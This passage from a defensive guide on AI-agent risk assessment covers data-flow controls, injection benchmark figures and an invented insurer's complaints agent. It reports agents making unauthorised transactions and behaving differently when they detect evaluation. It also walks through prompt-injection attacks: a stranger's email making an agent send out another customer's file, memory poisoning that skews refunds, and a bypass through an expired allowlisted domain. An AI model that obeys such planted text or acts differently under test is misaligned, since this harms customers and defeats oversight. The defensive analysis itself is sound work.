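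The mailbox agent has all three properties. Removing any one of them would break the path by which a stranger obtains a customer's address:

| Property removed | What the shop changes | Where the path breaks | What the shop gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Customers log in and choose a request from a list | The stranger's text never reaches the model | Customers can't explain a problem in their own words |
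| Private data | The agent sees only public manuals and policies | The agent has no address to find | Answers about particular orders |
| External communication | The agent writes drafts and a clerk sends them | The reply stays inside unless the clerk misses the address | The clerk's time |

External communication is usually the easiest capability to restrict without making an agent much less useful, according to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which reached personal accounts in June 2026, limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker, but this stops some features from working. Hostile text can still reach the model and make an answer wrong.

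Lists of approved destinations need regular checks. Willison describes a flaw in a Salesforce agent whose list still included an expired web domain. Researchers bought the domain and received customer data there.

The main criticism of both rules is that useful agents, such as those that answer customers' emails about their orders, often need all three properties. Meta acknowledges that some popular uses will not fit, such as background work where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Kim and colleagues describe the same conflict as a general trade-off between flexibility and security.

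Often the organisation can limit a property that it can't remove. Suppose code lets the agent open only orders that belong to the verified sender. The agent still reads strangers' text, holds private data and sends replies, so it would fail a strict reading of either rule. But a stranger who takes control of it through an email can obtain only their own records. For the shop, this restriction is probably better than having a clerk approve every message.

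The rules also leave many risks uncovered. Meta lists agents' own mistakes, excessive privileges and misinformation among the problems its rule does not solve. An agent that reads only public manuals and answers strangers would satisfy the rule and could still explain how to restart a recalled heater. Persistent memory creates another gap, because an outsider who influenced a note in one session can still affect the agent when it loads that note in the next.

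### Enforcing data-flow limits outside the model

CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, keeps all three properties but stops untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. It works in four steps:

1. One model reads only the trusted user's request and writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the values that the program needs, such as a date or an order number.
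3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its source and the people allowed to see it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks those labels against written policies and blocks the call or asks the user if a policy forbids it.

In this design, a hostile email can change a value but can't add a step to the program. The policies limit what a changed value can do. For example, a policy might let the agent send an address from an order only to the customer who placed it.

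CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with a security guarantee in its developers' tests on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel. An agent with no defence completed 84%. The loss is modest, but the figures come from 2025 models. The guarantee also covers only what the policies cover, so a false statement in an email can still end up in a summary, and a badly written policy can let data out.

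CaMeL assumes a trusted user who asks for something specific. The shop's standing request is only "answer this email", and the untrusted email contains the details that decide the next step. The shop could get similar protection from the level 2 version of its agent, in which the model only picks one of three fixed routines. A hostile email could then trigger the wrong routine, but it could not make the agent do anything outside those three.

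Designs like this help developers who build an agent from the start but, as Willison notes, not people who connect ready-made tools to a general assistant.

### Testing a control

How to test a control depends on what enforces it. If code in the order system rejects requests for other people's orders, the tester can request a few dozen such orders, try the likely ways around the check and read the settings. The same request should fail every time. Testing a control that depends on a model takes many more attempts, because the same attack may fail 99 times and succeed once.

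Developers now publish results for repeated attack attempts. Gray Swan, a security company, built a test from attacks that people submitted in public competitions. Its scenarios cover coding, tool use and control of a computer through its screen, and a successful attack would cause an irreversible harm such as data theft or an unintended payment. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports results on 1,810.

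| Model | Chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

In Anthropic's comparison, most of the models from other developers were between 24% and 53%. With a single attempt, Fable 5.1 failed 0.1% of the time. Small differences mean little because the test conditions were not identical. Anthropic tested its models without their special protections against prompt injection, but with misuse classifiers that passed 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model. OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on.

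The kind of work matters as well as the model. Fable 5.1's rate after 15 attempts was 4.1% when it controlled a computer through the screen, 0.3% in coding and zero in tool use. VentureBeat reported a much larger contrast in February's results for Claude Opus 4.6. No attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a coding environment, but when the model used a screen, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The shop should therefore connect its agent to the order system through a narrow tool rather than let it click through the staff's screens.

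Scores also depend on which attacks the test includes. The Decoder reported a 2.0% rate for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on an earlier version of Gray Swan's test. The September version, with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, gave 4.8% for the same model.

Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, ran 72 other scenarios ten times each in July. No attack succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with the equivalent review in OpenAI's Codex, which OpenAI has since updated. If all 720 attempts against one model were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4% when no attack succeeded. But ten runs of one scenario resemble each other, and treating each scenario as a single attempt raises that upper limit to about 4%.

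Willison describes an informal test particularly close to the shop's situation, a public challenge to extract a secret from an email agent running Opus 4.6. About 6,000 attempts all failed, but Willison still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage. Current models resist known attacks far better than 2025 models did, which is a good reason to lower a likelihood score, but not to remove the limit on what a successful attack could do.

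### Attackers who adapt and models that recognise tests

A fixed set of attacks doesn't show how well a defence withstands an attacker who studies it and changes tactics after each failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks of this kind and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

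Automated attackers have made such tests easier to run. OpenAI reports that its attacking model, GPT-Red, found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used this approach to train newer models, including Astra, which resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections. That is an improvement, but Astra had trained against attacks of this type, so a different attacker might succeed more often.

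Anthropic had an outside company, Apollo Research, attack auto mode's classifier, and then strengthened the classifier. Apollo retested it, including with some attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across the seen and unseen attacks, the share of harmful actions the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. In late August, Willison (2026) relayed a security researcher's claim to have bypassed auto mode about 80% of the time, using a method other than classic prompt injection. A buyer should ask whether the testers could adapt their attacks and whether they withheld some from the developer.

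Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents can change their behaviour during an evaluation, and OpenAI lists this among the limits of its own results. The shop can reduce the problem by placing test emails from invented customers in the normal queue, with the same format and timing as real mail. It should then compare the agent's tool calls in tests with those in the live logs. A difference wouldn't prove that the agent detected the test, but the shop would need to explain it before relying on the test results.

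### Human approval

A reviewer can stop a harmful action only if the approval request shows what will happen. OpenAI advises showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. A clerk asked to approve "Send the address on order 4471 to someone who did not place that order" can easily see the problem, which "Allow the agent to use email?" would hide. The clerk should also see the customer's original message and whether the action is reversible. Code has to produce these facts, because a summary by the agent could repeat an attacker's false explanation.

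Requiring approval for an agent's last step doesn't control its earlier steps. If the agent has already copied a customer's medical details into its notes, rejecting its draft email will not remove those details.

Evidence suggests that routine approval is a weak control. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. To find out whether they notice dangerous ones, it had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

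Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943 (89.6%). Anthropic published the study to support its decision to make auto mode the default, and the testers may have cared less about the damage because they were not working on their own projects. But even if real users were three times as attentive, they would miss more than half of such commands.

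People seem to pay more attention to larger and rarer decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, although many may have just wanted a different approach. If the mailbox agent writes 300 replies a day and each takes two minutes to check, a clerk would need ten hours to check them all. If code sends the clerk only the 12 most consequential replies, checking takes 24 minutes. The shop can mix in a few invented bad requests and record how many the clerk catches. If the clerk approves most of these, approval should not be listed in the register as a strong control.

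Code should also determine when an agent must ask for confirmation. In OpenAI's workplace tests, written instructions about when to seek confirmation cut harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Astra still made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant tests. These tests were deliberately difficult, but they show why the Australian Signals Directorate wants designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is needed.

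### Is the advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks realistic?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Some organisations have gone further. Anthropic reports that an Adobe team uses auto mode to build and check pricing pages for more than 90 countries, with engineers reviewing the finished changes. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. In Anthropic's June data, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off.

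Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, and coding agents are only part of the market, so the examples don't show how common such use is or whether it is safe. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, explains that the commercial pressure arises because a person who reviews every command becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

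The agencies' guidance is less absolute than that sentence suggests. It also recommends human approval for system resets and the deletion of critical records, which implies that agents will sometimes do risky work. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and expand an agent's autonomy as their confidence and assurance grow.

The advice works best as a starting point, if the shop judges "low-risk" as it does in triage, by what the agent can reach and do. The shop could begin by having the agent draft replies about parcels, using only the sender's own order. Once the lookup limit has passed its tests, the shop could let the agent send those replies, while staff continue to handle refunds and safety questions.

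### Accepting the risk that remains

Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are in place. ISO/IEC 42001 requires management to approve it, so the organisation has to settle which manager may accept what. The shop could use these rules:

| What remains | Who may accept it | For how long | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss the shop can easily absorb | The manager whose budget would pay | Up to 12 months | A test of each control and a range for the loss |
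| A loss that could close the shop | The owner or board | Up to 6 months | The same, checked by someone outside the project |
| Harm to outsiders below the limit for people | A senior manager outside the project | Up to 3 months | Tests of the live settings, the views of people affected and a working remedy |
| Harm to outsiders above that limit | Nobody | Not applicable | The shop reduces the risk or does not launch |

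These periods are a matter of judgement, but every acceptance needs an end date. Without one, a temporary exception becomes permanent when the person who granted it leaves. The permission should expire with the acceptance, so that the capability turns off if nobody reviews it. A significant change to the agent ends the acceptance early.

Accepting a loss to the shop differs from accepting harm to other people, because the owner chooses both risks but bears only the first. The owner also receives the savings from the agent, can find out the odds and can buy insurance. A customer hiding from a violent former partner receives little of the benefit, doesn't know the odds and can't take back an address once the former partner has it.

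A risk limit above zero is defensible because every business exposes outsiders to some risk. The shop's delivery vans could hit someone, and nobody expects it to get each pedestrian's consent. But van drivers follow public rules on licences, speed and insurance that the shop did not write, whereas the shop largely sets its own limit for the agent. It should therefore have to show that no reasonable further control is available, that people can reach a human and that it will pay for harm the agent causes. A notice at the bottom of an email helps, but it isn't consent, and a neighbour named in an old support case will never see it.

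For the leaked address, the entry in the register might read: "The order system refused all 200 test requests for other customers' orders on 14 January. The remaining route is open to someone who controls a customer's own email account. Replies no longer contain addresses. The operations director accepts the remaining risk until 14 April. Automatic sending switches off that day unless the acceptance is renewed."

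## A worked assessment of a complaints-handling agent

This example uses an invented insurer to show how the records, scores and decisions work together. All figures about the insurer are made up. Its agent handles 4,000 complaints a month. The agent reads a shared mailbox, searches claims files and a policy library, keeps information about customers in memory, sends email and pays refunds of up to £200. Nobody reads its replies before it sends them, and this is its first full assessment.

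The insurer uses the heater shop's impact scales, and its directors set limits before anyone examined the agent. The plausible loss to the company from any one risk must not exceed £50,000 a year. No single risk may carry more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a death per year, or lead to more than ten people a month being wrongly denied money.

### The inventory and the untrusted paths

| Part | What it can reach or do | Whose words can end up in it |
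|---|---|---|
| Model | Chooses its own steps (level 3) | Everyone listed below |
| Instructions | Set the tone and the refund rules | The complaints team |
| Mailbox connector | Reads and sends for the whole shared mailbox | Anyone with an email account |
| Claims connector | Reads all 250,000 claims files through one service account | Customers, garages, builders and staff |
| Policy library | 340 pages, of which 290 have no end date | Staff |
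| Memory | One store for customer notes and general lessons, with no expiry | The agent, so in effect anyone who complains |
| Send email | Any address, with attachments | The model writes the message |
| Refund | Up to £200 per complaint, paid to the account on the policy | The model chooses the amount |

Every run starts with an email from an outsider, so everything the agent does afterwards is tainted. One path runs from the email through the model to the claims search, and then out in the reply. On another path, content from the email is stored in memory and reaches the refund tool later, when a different customer complains.

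The claims files are a less obvious source of text written by outsiders. They contain builders' invoices and garages' notes, so a line planted in an invoice could reach the model months later, when the customer complains about the repair.

Only staff can edit the policy library, so an assessor who coloured only the untrusted data would leave the library uncoloured. Yet the harm that affects the most people in this case starts with a library page that became incorrect in September.

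### Three entries in the register

| | Disclosed file | False memory | Outdated page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | Stranger's email, claims search, reply | Customer's email, shared memory, later refund | Old library page, search, refusal |
| People affected | The customer in the file and anyone it names | Other customers with delayed repairs | Customers who paid for an emergency call-out |
| Consequence for the insurer | £20,000 to £150,000 | £21,600, or £180,000 at worst | About £9,700 |
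| Consequence for people (seriousness, number, duration, reversibility) | 4, 1, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3, 2, 2, 2 |
| Control | Code returns five fixed fields from the sender's own claim | Code calculates refunds; no free-text memory | Remove the page; check 137 refusals a month |
| Residual decision | Operations director accepts for three months | Head of claims accepts the loss for 12 months; operations director accepts the effect on customers for three | Operations director accepts for three months |

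All three risks exceed at least one limit before the controls are in place. The agent therefore only drafts replies and proposes refunds, and staff check both until the controls pass their tests.

### The disclosed file

A stranger sends a complaint that contains instructions for the agent. The agent follows them, searches for a named customer and emails that person's file to the stranger. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a public challenge with a similar attack, in which a planted email had to make an assistant call its email tool without permission. A search first had to find the planted email among others. The insurer's agent opens every complaint, so its attackers don't need a search to find theirs.

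The insurer assumes that ten hostile emails arrive each month and that each has a 1% chance of causing a disclosure. With 120 attempts a year, the annual chance of at least one disclosure is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%.

The 1% is an assumption, but there is some evidence to compare it with. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was 4.82% overall in scenarios where the agent used tools.

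In most scenarios, an attempt counted only if the agent also hid the attack from its user in its final answer. Nobody watches the complaints agent, so an attacker has no need to hide the attack. The rate at which models took the harmful action, whether or not they hid it, is therefore a closer match. It was about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1% to 3% for robust models such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. But the competitors could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not as real-world frequencies.

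Here is the same calculation with other success rates and everything else unchanged:

| Success per email | Comparable figure | Expected disclosures in a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Anthropic's single-attempt result for Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.12 | 11% |
| 0.21% | OpenAI's result for GPT-6 Astra | 0.25 | 22% |
| 1% | The insurer's assumption | 1.2 | 70% |
| 4.82% | Tool-use scenarios in the competition | 5.8 | 99.7% |

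The choice of model matters. OpenAI's figure for resisting indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, and a change of that size would cut the insurer's chance of a disclosure from 99% to 22%. But attackers can improve too, and OpenAI's automated attacker has already outperformed human testers, so the insurer can't treat the lower rates as permanent.

The 70% also depends on the attempts being independent, which they probably aren't. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The formula can therefore overstate the chance of at least one success.

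It does not cover what happens after that success. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks against the same model, at least half worked again for the Claude and GPT families. A stranger who finds one working email could therefore use it to collect several files before the insurer notices.

The directors' limit concerns deaths, so the insurer also has to estimate how often a disclosure leads to one. It assumes one death per 2,000 disclosures, for example because a violent former partner learns where somebody lives. This is the weakest figure in the assessment, because almost no evidence supports it. At a 1% success rate, the risk is 1.2 ÷ 2,000 = 0.0006, or 60 in 100,000 a year, which is 60 times the limit. At 0.1%, it is still six times the limit.

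So the decision is the same at either rate. To meet the limit by resisting attacks alone, the agent would have to fail less than once in 6,000 hostile emails. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 18,000 independent test emails with no failures. Even then, an attacker could write an email the testers hadn't thought of, so the insurer needs a control that doesn't depend on the model.

The claims system now checks the verified sender's address and returns only that customer's claim. It gives the agent five fixed fields (claim number, type, status, dates and amounts), which also keeps text from builders' invoices away from the model. Replies go only to the sender and carry no attachments.

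About 6% of complaints, or 240 a month, come from solicitors, relatives and other representatives whose address doesn't match the policy. Staff handle these at 15 minutes each, which takes 60 hours a month. The insurer should include those hours when it works out what the agent saves.

Removing addresses matters as much as restricting the search. Separated partners may still share a policy, so one could pass the sender check and obtain the other's new address without any prompt injection. With only the five fields available, that person could learn about a claim but not where the other lives.

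The claims system refused all 300 test requests for other people's files. Someone who controls a customer's email account or shares a policy with the customer can use the remaining route. The scores for consequences to people fall to 2, 1, 2 and 3. The operations director, who is outside the project, accepts the remaining risk until the end of March.

### The false memory

A customer with a late repair writes, "Your manager confirmed that £200 is the standard payment for any delay." The agent saves this as a general lesson. When other customers complain about delays, it retrieves the lesson and pays them £200 as well.

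The insurer receives 300 complaints a month about delayed repairs. It assumes that the search returns the false lesson for half of them and that the agent follows it in 40% of those cases. That gives 300 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 60 wrong refunds a month. If the average overpayment is £120, the loss is £7,200 a month, or £21,600 by the time a quarterly audit finds it. At worst, all 300 customers each month would get £200 they were not owed, which would cost £180,000 in a quarter and exceed the company's limit.

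The team first proposed a daily refund limit of £2,000, because the agent normally pays out about £1,200 a day. That limit would never have stopped the extra refunds caused by the false lesson, which average only £240 a day. It is still useful against a sudden burst of payments.

Overpayments could harm customers if the insurer asked 180 of them to return money they had already spent, so the insurer decides in advance not to ask. A false lesson could also lower refunds. The agent might refuse one customer for a good reason, then save the lesson "delays under a month get no refund". Under the same assumptions, it would wrongly refuse 60 people a month, six times the limit, and most of them wouldn't know the refusal was wrong. This could happen without an attacker, and the ratings in the register are for this worse case.

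The insurer deletes the general lessons and replaces customer notes with two fixed fields, for preferred language and contact method. Code calculates each refund from the repair dates in the claims system. A staff member decides any payment the formula doesn't cover.

Garages enter those dates, and one in a sample of 100 was wrong. If the same share holds for all 300 complaints, about three people a month will get the wrong refund, at a total cost of no more than £600. The head of claims, whose budget would cover the loss, can accept it for 12 months. The operations director must separately accept the effect on customers, and that acceptance lasts only three months, so the insurer has to review the entry when it expires.

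### The outdated page

Until September, customers had 14 days to claim back the cost of an emergency plumber or electrician. The insurer then extended the deadline to 60 days and added a new page to the library, but nobody removed the old one. The search often returns the old page because its wording is closer to what customers write. Before the agent was introduced, the staff who handled these complaints would have heard about the change at a team meeting.

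The insurer assumes that the search returns the old page for 2% of complaints, so 4,000 × 0.02 = 80 people a month are affected without any attacker. It can check this assumption by running last month's complaints through the search and counting how often the page appears.

Not every model would follow the page every time. Ahmed and colleagues tested four open models that were told to follow the document, and an outdated document overturned between 17% and 91% of correct answers, depending on the model and subject. At those rates, 80 complaints would lead to 14 to 73 wrongful refusals. But no model has learned this deadline in training, as with the heater shop's returns policy, so the insurer plans for all 80 complaints to be wrongly refused.

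This risk needs separate scores for customers and the insurer because the insurer can gain from an error that harms its customers. If the average refusal is worth £110 and the insurer finds the error after three months, 240 people will have lost a total of £26,400. If one in 20 challenges the decision, the insurer pays those 12 people £1,320 and spends £8,400 (£700 each) on handling their cases, a total of £9,720. It keeps the other £25,080 of its customers' money, which leaves it £16,680 better off after handling costs. A register that scored only the impact on the company would show a minor cost, well within the limit, and the accounts would show a gain.

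The loss is an inconvenience for most customers, but some will have borrowed to pay the plumber or left other repairs undone, so the insurer rates the seriousness as 3.

The insurer removes the old page the same day, without waiting for anyone to check that the new one is complete. Experiments in *HoH* (2025) support removing the old page first. Models gave more harmful answers when they retrieved only outdated passages than when they retrieved nothing relevant, because in the second case they more often showed that they were unsure. Adding outdated passages to current ones also made answers worse, so adding the new page without removing the old one isn't enough.

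Each remaining page gets a line stating when it stops applying. Ahmed and colleagues also found that models sometimes follow a document even after identifying it as outdated, so for the deadlines that decide refunds, code inserts the current figure from a table.

The insurer also has to notice the next outdated page, which it can do by checking a random sample of refusals against the current policy each month. The sample should be large enough to detect an error at the limit of ten people a month. The agent refuses about 600 complaints a month, so a sample of 20 would have a 94% chance of including at least one of the 80 wrongful refusals, but only a 29% chance if there were ten. To raise that 29% to 90%, the insurer has to check about 137 refusals a month, which takes 23 hours at ten minutes each.

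The insurer agrees to do this for the first three months. Each refusal also includes instructions for reaching a person, and the insurer pays the customers it has already refused, without waiting for them to complain. The operations director accepts the remaining risk that an outdated page will affect a few people a month until a check finds it.

### Adding medical records

In February, the insurer proposes to connect the agent to medical records so that it can handle complaints about injury claims. The connector would use one service account to read the records of 60,000 people. Adding a connector triggers a reassessment, so the assessor reviews the existing entries before anyone switches the connector on.

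| Entry | Reopen it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Connector record | Yes, with a new column | New system, new account and 60,000 people's health data |
| Send email | Yes | The tool is the same, but it could now send a diagnosis |
| Refund | No | Code still calculates refunds from repair dates |
| Memory | Brief check | The two fixed fields should not be able to hold medical details |
| Policy library | Yes, for pages on injury and illness | Pages that the agent rarely used would now decide complaints |
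| Impact record | Yes | Family histories name relatives who have no contact with the insurer |
| Disclosed file | Yes, in full | The sender check covers only the claims system |
| False memory | No, if the memory check passes | The path to refunds has not changed |
| Outdated page | Yes | A wrongful refusal could delay treatment, so its seriousness may rise to 4 |

The disclosed file is the most urgent entry. The medical system identifies people by patient number, not by policy number or email address, so the check that passed 300 tests doesn't apply to it. Until the insurer builds and tests an equivalent check, the estimated chance of a disclosure through the new connector goes back to 70% a year. The leaked data would also be more sensitive.

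The assessor also finds a new threat that involves no attacker. The agent could reveal medical details to people who share a customer's email account. If 200 complaints a month concern injuries and 3% of those customers share an account with someone at home, the agent would send medical details to six shared accounts a month. A partner or parent could learn about an illness or a pregnancy even if the reply is accurate and goes to the right address.

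The earlier approval still covers the version without medical records, which can keep running until its acceptances expire. The connector stays off because that approval doesn't cover the new version. The operations director can't simply extend the old acceptance, because its evidence is about a different system.

The insurer eventually chooses a narrower design. A member of staff reads the medical record and selects "supports the claim", "does not support the claim" or "unclear", and the agent receives only that value. A stranger's email can therefore no longer be used to extract a diagnosis from the agent. At ten minutes per complaint, reviewing 200 complaints a month takes staff about 33 hours. The design still needs its own assessment, since a wrong selection could cause someone to lose a payment.

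### Comparison with Singapore's client onboarding case

*Securing Agentic AI*, the June 2026 addendum from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, includes an automated client onboarding system among its worked examples. The approach begins much like the insurer's. The assessor maps the agent's workflow, looks for points where an attacker could exploit a weakness, assesses the risks from the agent's capabilities, and chooses controls to reduce them. An assessor who applied this approach to the complaints agent would find the disclosed file and the poisoned version of the false memory, since both start with an outsider's email. The addendum also has controls for each stage of development, which would have helped the insurer restrict the claims search before launch.

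An assessor looking for threat actors has no reason to check the outdated page, although it affects 80 people a month. In client onboarding, the equivalent might be a system that turns away an honest applicant because of an old identity rule. Neither case compromises the system's security. A security assessment also doesn't need a separate score and limit for the people affected, so it wouldn't show that the insurer profits from its wrongful refusals. The addendum is a guide to securing agents, so these gaps reflect its purpose more than a fault.
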